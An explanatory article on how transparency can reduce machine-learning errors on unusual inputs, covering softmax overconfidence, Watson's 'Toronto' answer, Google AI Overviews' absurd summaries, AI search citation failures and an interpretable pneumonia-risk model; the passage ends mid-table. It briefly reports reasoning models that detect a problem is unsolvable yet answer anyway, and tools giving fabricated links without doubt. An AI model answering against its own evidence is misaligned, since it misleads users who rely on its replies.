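# Transparency as a way to reduce machine-learning errors on unusual inputs

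## What transparency and unusual inputs mean in machine learning

In machine learning, engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. The resulting program, called a model, can usually process any input of the right format, including inputs that look nothing like the examples. For example, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. They then gave the classifier photographs of house numbers. It could output only the ten classes, so it labeled every house number as an animal or a vehicle. It assigned these labels an average probability of 80.0%, compared with 94.9% for its labels on CIFAR-10 test photographs.

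Transparency is the degree to which people can inspect how a machine-learning system reaches its outputs and understand what they find. An unusual input is one that is rare in, absent from or unlike the training data, whether it arises naturally or somebody makes it on purpose. Designing systems to be transparent is one proposed way to reduce errors on such inputs. Inspection may expose faults that ordinary testing misses, because such testing mostly uses ordinary inputs.

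### Origins in safety engineering

The principle comes from safety engineering and predates today's large neural networks. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with advanced AI, published *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which presents the principle as one common view because its author found a consensus hard to identify. Testers can get some assurance from black-box testing, in which they feed inputs to a system and check the outputs without knowing what happens in between. If they can also inspect the system's workings, they have more ways to check its reliability. MIRI quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who in 1977 likened AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who could start the enchanted brooms but not stop them. She wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit", as one way to keep them under human control.

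MIRI's other main source is the engineer Nusser (2009), who explained in *Robust learning in safety-related domains* why specialists distrust neural networks even when these score very well on the available data: nobody can prove that such a network will perform well on every possible combination of inputs. Nusser's work included the firing of car airbags, where a wrong decision cannot be undone. Testing every combination is impractical, because a system with only thirty yes-or-no input variables (the quantities a model receives, such as a patient's age) already has more than a billion possible inputs. Certifiers of conventional software can often check every path through the program instead, but Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, points out that the number of intermediate quantities in a neural network makes this infeasible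 too.

*Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* (Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann, 2008) plots a support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary between two classes of points. The machine separated the data acceptably, but its decision changed arbitrarily in a region with no data. The paper proposes building the model from small submodels that each use only two or three input variables, so that an engineer can plot every submodel and see its output everywhere, including regions without data. In a demonstration with three input variables, three clusters of 50 points lay around a central cluster of 100, and the model had to separate the outer points from the central ones without misclassifying any central point. The first submodel missed 53 of the 150 outer points. A second, which used a different pair of variables, correctly classified all but four of those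 53. The method needs an expert who knows what the output should be in regions without data. It also gives up some predictive power, although how much accuracy a readable model must lose is disputed.

One reader of MIRI's companion post on the forum LessWrong, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, argued that reviewers who see the source code are influenced by it and skip tests they would otherwise have written. The reader therefore preferred severe black-box testing alone, with no inspection. The concern is fair, and a team can address it by assigning the tests to people who have not seen the code. But severe testing still misses inputs that no tester thinks of.

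### Four meanings of transparency

"Transparency" has at least four meanings. In the strictest sense, it means that a person can read the calculation itself. A ten-line scoring table or a short decision tree is a glass-box model, because a person can check all of it and work out its output for an input nobody has ever tried. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) classes such models as inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard instead of controlling it. The paper compares this to leaving the hydrogen out of an airship instead of adding equipment to keep it from igniting. In a readable model, engineers can likewise spot a rule that captures some quirk of the data and remove it.

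Most powerful models are opaque, and engineers often use a separate method after training to explain their outputs. This is called post-hoc explanation. For example, a map can show which pixels mattered most to an image classifier. A post-hoc explanation helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computed. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count post-hoc explanation as inherently safe design because "the interpretation is not the decision rule that is actually used".

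A product can also display its confidence, the probability that the model attaches to its own answer, or list the sources it drew on. Neither display exposes the calculation, but both give the user something to check. The worth of a confidence figure depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy: answers given at 80% should be right about 80% of the time. (The classifier that turned house numbers into animals and vehicles gave its answers at 80% and was right 0% of the time.)

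Finally, a system can keep a record of its inputs, intermediate results and actions. According to Valentin, data recording is one of the twelve principles for automated driving that eleven automotive companies published in 2019. Investigators need this record after a failure, although it does not prevent that failure and may show what happened without showing why.

Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research complained to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the field had no clear picture of the term: "transparent to whom, and in what fashion?" In the same article, Anders Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, said that a programmer wants to know why an input led to an output, a lawyer wants to know about liability, and a gadget's owner mainly wants it to work. *Transparency* (Weller, 2017) adds that the benefits vary with the context and that objective measures are hard to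 find. A claim that a system is transparent therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of transparency and the audience.

### Four kinds of unusual input

Unusual inputs differ as well, both in where they come from and in what a good system would do with them.

- Rare inputs come from the same population as the training data, but few or no training examples resemble them. A patient with an uncommon combination of illnesses is one.
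- Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source or population. House numbers are out-of-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and so may be scans from a hospital that uses a different machine.
- Nonsensical inputs have no right answer. Random noise has no correct label, and a question about something that does not exist has no correct reply except to point this out.
- Deliberately crafted inputs are the work of somebody who searches for a change that misleads the model. The change can be so small that a person would hardly notice it.

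These categories overlap, since a crafted image can also be nonsense. The distinction matters mostly because each kind of input needs a different response. An unusual patient still needs a diagnosis, so a system that gives no answer has also failed. When the input is noise, the system should abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person.

### Why confidence stays high far from the data

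A model's confidence often does not fall when an input is unfamiliar. Understanding why requires following the numbers through a network.

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights that were set in training, adds up the products and adds a constant. In a ReLU network (short for rectified linear unit) the unit then replaces a negative result with zero. These results are the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. The last layer skips the replacement and gives one raw score for each class, the logit. A formula known as softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

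$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

Here $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Logits of −97, −99 and −100 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An input that fits every class badly can therefore still produce a confident answer if it fits one class slightly less badly than the others.

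Suppose a model has two classes, "ill" and "healthy", and a single input $x$, a blood measurement on a scale where zero is the borderline. After training, the logit is $2x$ for "ill" and always 0 for "healthy", so the confidence in "ill" is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. This is 88% at $x = 1$ and 98.2% at $x = 2$. Suppose also that no patient in the training data had a value above 2. For a patient at $x = 10$, the formula still gives a confidence of over 99.9999%. No training case supports that figure, which comes from extending the line $2x$ beyond the data. The reading of 10 might be due to a different disease or a broken instrument. Testing the model on more patients from the same clinic would probably not reveal this, since their values would also be below 2. Anyone who can read the formula and knows the range of the training data can quickly see the problem.

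In a 2019 paper, Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks behave in the same way. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input, like $2x$ plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, a path that moves outwards from zero in a fixed direction must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, so the logit with the largest slope increases its lead over the others, and softmax pushes that class's probability towards 100%. This holds for almost every direction, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes.

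The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so for images the evidence has to come from experiments. Hein and colleagues measured average confidence on several kinds of input and also tested a remedy unrelated to transparency. They added noise images to the training data and penalised the network for confidence on them, including on noise they had altered to make confidence as high as possible.

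| Input to the CIFAR-10 classifier | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, with noise training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other classes | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Random noise, smoothed | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |
| Test photographs altered to mislead | 100.0% | 63.3% |

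With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. The remedy worked very well on noise and fairly well on house numbers, and it did not raise the error rate on normal photographs. It made no difference on photographs of other everyday things, which are arguably the most likely unusual inputs in practice. The theorem also still applies to the retrained network, which reached 99.9% confidence on noise multiplied by a large enough factor (a median of 45, compared with 8 before retraining).

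Particular designs produce this sort of overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distance between the input and the training examples, gives almost equal probability to every class when the input is far from all of those examples. Their first theorem does not directly cover current language models, which mostly use other components, although these models also use softmax to choose among tokens, the chunks of text they process as single units.

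A displayed confidence score is least trustworthy on unusual inputs, where a user most needs it. A rule that the system should abstain when its confidence is below some threshold has the same weakness. Varshney and Alemzadeh made a similar point, that the distance from the boundary between two classes is "fairly meaningless" as a sign of confidence where there are no training examples. They recommend always sending cases with a rare combination of input variables to a person.

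### Before release, during use and after a failure

Transparency could reduce errors at three stages, each with different requirements. The first is before release, when a specialist can read the model and look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. This requires a glass-box model or a faithful explanation, and a reader who knows the subject well enough to recognise a bad rule. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) places transparency at this stage, alongside formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. It treats detecting errors at run time as a separate strategy, with tools such as uncertainty estimates and detectors for out-of-distribution inputs.

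During use, an operator who sees a low confidence figure, a poor source or an odd intermediate result can overrule the answer, but Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a person can step in only where decisions are slow enough; when a system acts within milliseconds, the only choice is an automatic stop, like the dead man's switch on a train. Time matters less after a failure, and engineers who have a record and can inspect the model may find the cause and repair it. Otherwise, they might only block the one input that drew complaints.

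At all three moments, someone has to look at the system and understand what they see. MIRI thought that a system of 200 logical rules may well be easier to follow than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but was unsure whether this still holds at 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, when no one can read either from end to end. People can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a given statement. The type of method also doesn't determine how transparent a system is, since a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be as obscure as a large neural network. Formal proof has a related limit, which MIRI takes from the computer scientist John Fox. A guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use, which makes it less reliable for unusual inputs, since these are largely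 the ones that nobody anticipated.

MIRI also asked how much a system's transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the interface people use to inspect it. A good interface might make an obscure model much easier to follow, and a poor one can hide what a simple system is doing. The summary's example, from outside machine learning, is Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft that US forces shot down in 1988 partly because the missile system aboard the USS Vincennes had an unclear interface.

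## Odd questions answered in public: Watson's "Toronto" and Google's invented idioms

In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM, played the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two leading champions. The last clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. Jennings and Rutter both answered Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" (contestants must phrase their answers as questions). According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, the five question marks indicated that Watson had little confidence in its answer.

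Watson calculated a confidence for every answer. On most clues it could stay silent when its confidence was low, but the rules of the final round required every contestant to answer.

### How Watson arrived at Toronto

Watson ran hundreds of language-analysis algorithms on each clue to produce candidate answers and gather evidence for each one. Its confidence in a candidate rose when more algorithms arrived at it independently. Watson scored each candidate separately, by comparing its evidence with the evidence behind earlier answers, so the scores did not have to add up to 100%. Unlike a softmax classifier, Watson could therefore rate every candidate as poor, and on this clue it did. Members of the team put its confidence in Toronto at about 14% and in Chicago, its second choice, at about 11%. *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) instead put its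 confidence in Toronto at about 30%. Both figures for Toronto are well below the 50% or so that Watson normally needed before it would answer.

David Ferrucci, who led the project, gave several reasons for the mistake. *Jeopardy!* category titles only weakly suggest what kind of answer the writers want, so Watson gave them little weight, and the clue itself did not include the words "U.S. city". Several American towns are also named Toronto, and the Canadian city's baseball team plays in the American League. Chris Welty, also on the team, suspected the grammar. The second half of the clue leaves out the noun "airport" and the verb, so Watson may have got nothing from it. Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* gives a simpler summary of Ferrucci's view, that the machine probably did not register that the city had to be American.

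These explanations are plausible, but they were given afterwards by the people who built Watson, and nobody outside IBM could test them, for instance by rerunning the clue with the missing words put back. The list of candidates did at least show that the right answer, Chicago, had come a close second. Watson's search had found it, so the fault must have been in how Watson weighed the evidence. An engineer would have drawn a different lesson if Chicago had been missing from the list.

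### Why the stake was small

IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* reports that Watson staked only $947 of its $36,681. It finished the game with $35,734, more than three times Rutter's total, and later won the two-game match. Ferrucci told reporters that the system knew it did not know the answer and so had bet intelligently.

That account has the order of events wrong, because contestants choose their stakes in the final round before they see the clue. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, describe a statistical model, fitted to Watson's results on thousands of old final-round categories, that estimated from the category title alone how likely Watson was to answer correctly. To choose a stake, the program combined this estimate with the three scores and a simulation of how human contestants usually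 bet. The estimate tended to be unusually low for US Cities, as it did for US Presidents and Shakespeare. The modest stake therefore came from Watson's record on this type of question, and presumably from its large lead, rather than from doubt about Toronto, which was not yet a candidate.

A record of past performance on similar questions is a useful warning for unusual inputs because it comes from outside the process that may be failing, whereas confidence in a particular answer depends on that process. But keeping such a record requires enough similar questions, and a truly novel input has none.

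### When Watson could stay silent

On ordinary clues a contestant answers only after pressing a buzzer. A correct answer earns the clue's value, a wrong one loses the same amount, and silence leaves the score unchanged. If $p$ is the chance of being right and $D$ is the clue's value, the expected gain from answering is

$$pD - (1-p)D = (2p-1)D,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above 50%. Watson's default threshold was near 50% for this reason. An on-screen panel displayed its top three candidates, with their confidence and the current threshold, as an IBM employee described on the first evening of the contest. If the airport clue had come up in an ordinary round, Watson would have kept quiet at 14%, and viewers would have seen Toronto only as an entry on that panel.

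The calculation also works when an error loses more or less than a correct answer gains. If a correct answer gains $G$, an error loses $L$ and silence does neither, a system should answer only when $p$ exceeds $L/(L+G)$. If an error loses nine times as much as a correct answer gains, the threshold is 90%.

Staying silent could also hurt Watson, however. Tesauro and colleagues found that its confidence threshold for the first chance to answer should ideally have been below 50%, because opponents were likely to score on clues it left alone. They thought 50% may still have been prudent, since Watson was slightly overconfident around that level and its wrong answers often revealed the right one to the other players. Near the end of a game, the best threshold could change a lot. Suppose Watson has $4,000, the leader has $10,000 and the last ordinary clue is worth $1,200. If Watson stays silent,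 it can't catch up even by doubling its score in the final round, so it should answer however low its confidence. When Watson's lead was large enough to guarantee a win, the program stopped Watson from buzzing at any confidence if a wrong answer could put that win at risk.

A Daily Double clue also requires an answer from whoever selects it. In the same game Watson reached one with only 32% confidence in its best answer, said it would guess, and was right. This doesn't count against the confidence figure, because about a third of answers given at 32% should be right. Welty claimed that Watson's figures did behave this way, with half of its 50% answers correct and four-fifths of its 80% answers. A single answer, whether it is Toronto or a lucky guess, is very little evidence about calibration.

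### Coverage and selective risk

Watson's engineers judged it partly by its precision on the fraction of clues it chose to answer, and researchers now use much the same pair of numbers for any system that can abstain. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the share of errors among those answers. For $n$ questions, let $s_i$ be the confidence on question $i$, let $e_i$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $t$ be the threshold. If $A$ is the set of questions with $s_i \geq t$, then

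$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A|}{n}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} e_i.$$

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 14 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its risk is 14%. The operator then sets a threshold, and the system answers only 80 of the questions, with four errors. Coverage falls to 80% and selective risk to 5%. The threshold removes ten errors but also withholds ten correct answers, and somebody has to handle all 20 unanswered questions another way.

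Suppose the system also gets ten strange questions and answers them all confidently and wrongly. These answers all pass the threshold, so the system now makes 14 errors in 90 answers, a risk of about 16%. That is higher than the risk on the original questions without a threshold, though answering all 110 questions would have been worse, with 24 errors. Coverage rises slightly, from 80% to 82%, so an operator who watches only how often the system abstains would see nothing wrong.

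A stricter threshold may not help. Suppose the operator raises it until only 40 of the ordinary questions remain, with one error among them. If the system is even more confident in its answers to the ten strange questions, those all remain too, and the risk is 11 in 50, or 22%, because the threshold has removed correct answers while keeping wrong ones. Abstention by threshold works only if confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

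In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel set a standard baseline for this problem in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their detector used only the network's highest softmax probability. Across several vision, language and speech tasks, wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs tended to score lower than correct answers, so the score was useful for ranking cases. But it was not reliable as a probability, since a handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

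### How well current models judge their own answers

The same gap between ranking and calibration appears in current language models. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to settle them. An audit removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. The model had given the remaining 87 an average chance of 61.7%, and it solved nine of them, or 10.3%.

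| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The expected calibration error summarizes such a table by averaging the gap between the last two columns over the rows, weighted by the number of cases in each. Here it is 51 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated model would score zero. The Brier score averages $(p_i - y_i)^2$ over individual cases, where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored if it had assigned 50% to every case.

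Even so, the ranking had some value. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Four of the 17 conjectures with a stated chance of 75% or more succeeded, compared with five of the other 70. Pursuing only those 17 would have meant a coverage of 20% and a selective risk of 76%, down from 90% for all 87. Khaitan and colleagues point out that the model had picked the problems itself and that some of the nine successes used related arguments, so the exact figures are uncertain. The overconfidence is too large for either point to explain.

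In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and some asked for a particular word from a well-known book. A quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, scored 0.367.

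On the unknowable questions, models tended to fall back to 25% confidence, and the better ones were somewhat underconfident. The worst overconfidence was on other questions. Most of Flash-Lite's was on spatial puzzles and word lookups, which look like ordinary questions with ordinary answers. Obviously impossible questions seem easier for models to handle than questions that only look easy, though 25% is also an obvious default with four options.

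Declining to answer is a separate skill from stating a sensible probability. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that have no known answer, lack necessary details, rest on a false premise or otherwise don't allow a definite reply. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. A careful instruction at the start of the conversation helped, but the researchers did not think it cured the underlying weakness. The cause may be partly in how models turn what they compute into a reply, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often detect internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway.

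These results come from different models and kinds of question, so they do not show a single trend. They still give designers reason to test a model's stated confidence on the intended task before relying on a threshold, and to include questions in the test that should get no answer.

### Glue on pizza and invented idioms

Google released AI Overviews, which places a machine-written summary above ordinary search results, to the US public in May 2024. Users soon shared summaries that told people to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reported that some of this advice came from decade-old joke comments. In its own account, *AI Overviews*, Google said some of the shared screenshots were fake but accepted that odd and inaccurate summaries had appeared.

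AI Overviews relies on retrieval, which means the software looks up documents before the language model writes anything. The search engine ranks pages from its index by how well they match the user's query. The software then passes the query and text from high-ranking pages to the language model, which summarizes the text, and the product adds links to the pages. Retrieval lets the model use information that was not in its training data, and the links let readers check the summary against its sources.

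Ranking is weak here because it is relative. Some page will always come first, even though it may be a poor one, just as softmax will always favour some class. Common questions usually have many serious pages, which push the jokes down the list, but "How many rocks should I eat?" had hardly any. Google said that practically nobody had searched for this before the screenshots spread, and it called the shortage of good pages a "data void" or "information gap". Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* quotes the company as saying that the void did contain a satirical piece, which had also been republished on a geological software site. A model can give absurd advice by summarising such a page accurately.

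Liz Reid, Google's head of search, announced two changes that address different parts of this process, according to Android Central's *Google's Head of Search says those erroneous AI Overview results will be fixed*. Google would limit how much the summaries drew on user-written content, such as forum comments, which removes some bad pages before they reach the model. It would also try to detect nonsensical queries, a form of abstention that depends on the question and not on the model's confidence in its answer, so it could work even when that confidence is badly calibrated. Both changes have drawbacks, since forums are often the only places where people have discussed an obscure washing machine fault, and a nonsense detector will sometimes reject a sincere question.

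In April 2025, users found that Google's AI Overviews still explained one type of nonsense, made-up sayings typed into the search box with the word "meaning" after them. *"You Can't Lick a Badger Twice"*, a *Wired* article by Brian Barrett, described the trend and took its title from the best-known example. AI Overviews explained that saying as meaning that nobody can trick the same person a second time. It interpreted "a loose dog won't surf" as a playful way to say that something is unlikely to happen. A Google spokesperson told *Wired* that when a search is nonsensical or has a false premise, the company's systems try to find the most relevant results in the limited material available, and sometimes also show a summary to provide context.

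An invented idiom is harder to detect than a question about eating rocks, because real idioms are often just as strange and people who hear an unfamiliar one would ask for its meaning in the same way. Google's explanation of the badger phrase was a sensible reading of the words, but it presented the phrase as an established saying when it should have said that no such saying seemed to exist.

Retrieval could in principle help here, because a search engine can check whether a phrase occurs anywhere in its index. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of whether language models abstain on things that do not exist, combined pieces of real terms and names into plausible new ones and then discarded any that occurred in a web-scale collection of text. A search product that ran a similar check and found no match could put "no source uses this phrase" at the top of its reply. It would sometimes mistake a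 regional saying that nobody has written down for an invented one, but the statement about sources would still be true.

More recent evidence on nonsense questions mostly comes from language models tested outside search pages. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench puts questions with meaningless premises to over 80 models. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every vendor's models accepted such prompts at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Anthropic's Claude models then began to object to more than 70% of them, with GPT and Gemini models well behind. Arena, which hosts the benchmark, says that three AI models grade each response as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance, and that they agree about 80% of the time. One judge is a Claude model, but the other two come from OpenAI and Google, so favouritism is unlikely to explain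 so wide a gap.

AI Overviews uses Gemini models, so their weak benchmark results are relevant to it. But the product adds its own search results and filters, and may show no summary for some queries. The model's benchmark score therefore does not establish how the search page now treats an invented idiom. A handful of trial searches would not establish this either, because Google can block a phrase that has become famous without changing how it handles new ones.

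### Source links and the people who follow them

The links beneath a summary were supposed to guard against this sort of error, and they did help readers trace bad advice to old jokes afterward. But for a link to prevent an error while someone is using the summary, it has to lead to the right page, the page has to be trustworthy and support the claim, and the reader has to open it.

Links often fail at the start of that sequence. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and chose an excerpt from each article that brought up the original in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. They then gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher,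 date and web address.

The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and xAI's Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. Of Grok 3's 200 links, 154 led to an error page. ChatGPT identified 134 of the 200 articles incorrectly but expressed doubt in only 15 of its replies, and it never declined to answer. Most people don't use these tools to identify articles from excerpts, and the test did not include AI Overviews, so the error rates don't measure the chance that a typical link is bad. The test does show that a tool can produce a convincing link without having found the page.

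A larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, covered more ordinary questions. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published it in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news, in 14 languages. They judged accuracy and sourcing, among other things, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. Sourcing problems were the most common, with 31% of replies having a serious fault such as a missing source or one that did not support the claim. A fifth had major accuracy problems. The raters work for organisations that compete with these products for readers, so their ratings call for some caution, but they were also well placed to notice when an assistant misreported their own stories.

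Even a perfect link doesn't help a reader who ignores it. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, a Pew Research Center study by Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb published in July 2025, examined nearly 69,000 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing records. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of these cases. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% of visits without one.

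The comparison is observational. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of query than others, so the summary may not be the only reason people clicked less. Some may have wanted only a quick fact they could judge for themselves. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, though. If 1,000 people see a wrong summary and click at this rate, about ten will open a source, and some of them will reach a page that repeats the mistake. People suspicious of a strange answer might check more often than average, but the study did not measure them separately.

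Unlike a link, Watson's confidence figure worked whether or not anyone looked at it, because on every ordinary clue a program compared it with the threshold before Watson could buzz in. A search product could use its sources in a similar way, by automatically checking that each cited page exists and supports the sentence beside it, and withholding the summary if the check fails. This would catch broken links and false attributions, but it would have passed the advice about rocks, since the page really did recommend eating them.

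## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s a large American project compared machine-learning methods for deciding which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit and which it could treat at home. One method produced if-then rules that people could read. One of these rules predicted that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

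Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule came from how hospitals treated asthmatic patients with pneumonia. The hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. The pattern in the records was real, but it depended on this care, and the project's goal was to predict risk before anyone had decided on care. A model that followed the rule would have rated asthmatic patients as low-risk, and a hospital that trusted it would have sent them home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

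An asthmatic patient sent home from the hospital is an unusual input, although her chart looks ordinary. The records include many patients with the same age, temperature and history, but almost none who went without intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) makes the same point about a later model, which was very accurate on test data but would badly underestimate the risk to an asthmatic patient who had not already received treatment. Ordinary testing could not expose the fault because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the dangerous rule improved the model's score.

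### Why the project did not use its neural network

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The project measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one set of records the neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. On another set the gap was only about 0.02.

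The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it gives each input variable a single weight, so they could change the asthma weight from negative to zero or to a positive number. They also knew of ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received prompt, intensive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The researchers had found the asthma rule only because the study happened to include a different, readable method.

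Nobody seems to have confirmed that the network had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues reasonably infer that it had, because a weaker method had found the pattern. Choosing logistic regression instead also had a drawback. If the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 persisted in practice, logistic regression would have ranked many patients less well, and some of those mistakes could have been dangerous too. In a talk on transparent machine learning, Caruana (2017) imagined a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and said that it would still be unsafe until a human expert could understand and edit it.

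### A model made of curves

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a method that promised both accuracy and readability. A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives every input variable its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. Their version, called GA2M, also includes some pairs of variables:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death and $x_j$ is the patient's value for variable $j$. The curve $f_j$ converts that value into points, and $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of values. The constant $\beta_0$ is the baseline. The left-hand side is the log-odds, so a total score $s$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. In logistic regression every $f_j$ must be a straight line, whereas a GAM allows any shape.

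The software learns the shapes by boosting, which builds a model from many small corrections. At first all the curves are flat and every patient has the baseline risk. Suppose this is 10%, but 14% of the patients over 70 died and only 5% of the younger ones. The errors, meaning the outcomes (1 for a death and 0 for survival) minus the predicted probabilities, average +0.04 above 70 and −0.05 below. A small decision tree that can use only age finds this split, and the software raises the age curve slightly above 70 and lowers it slightly below. It then fits a tree for the next variable to the remaining errors, and goes through the whole list of variables many times. Thousands of trees may contribute to the age curve, but because each depends only on age, they add up to a single graph that a person can read.

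The researchers fitted the pneumonia model 100 times on random resamples of the training patients and averaged the results to reduce the influence of chance. The variation among the 100 versions gave them rough error bars for each curve. Last, they added pairs of variables by searching the remaining errors for combinations that the separate curves could not explain. They kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs among the model's 46 input variables. One was age and cancer, because cancer raised the predicted risk most in the youngest adults.

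*InterpretML* (2019) describes a widely used version of the method, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft distributes as free software.

### Reading and editing the curves

A clinician reads the model by finding the patient's value on each graph and noting the height of the curve. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is flat at −0.27 up to about age 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which more than doubles the odds of death. Pairs of features appear as heat maps, with colour in place of height.

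The asthma term works the same way. A hypothetical patient whose other terms cancel out might have a baseline score of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. An asthma term of −0.5 would lower her score to −2.7 and her predicted risk to about 6%. If an editor sets the term to zero, her predicted risk returns to 10%.

| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as learned | −2.7 | 6.3% |
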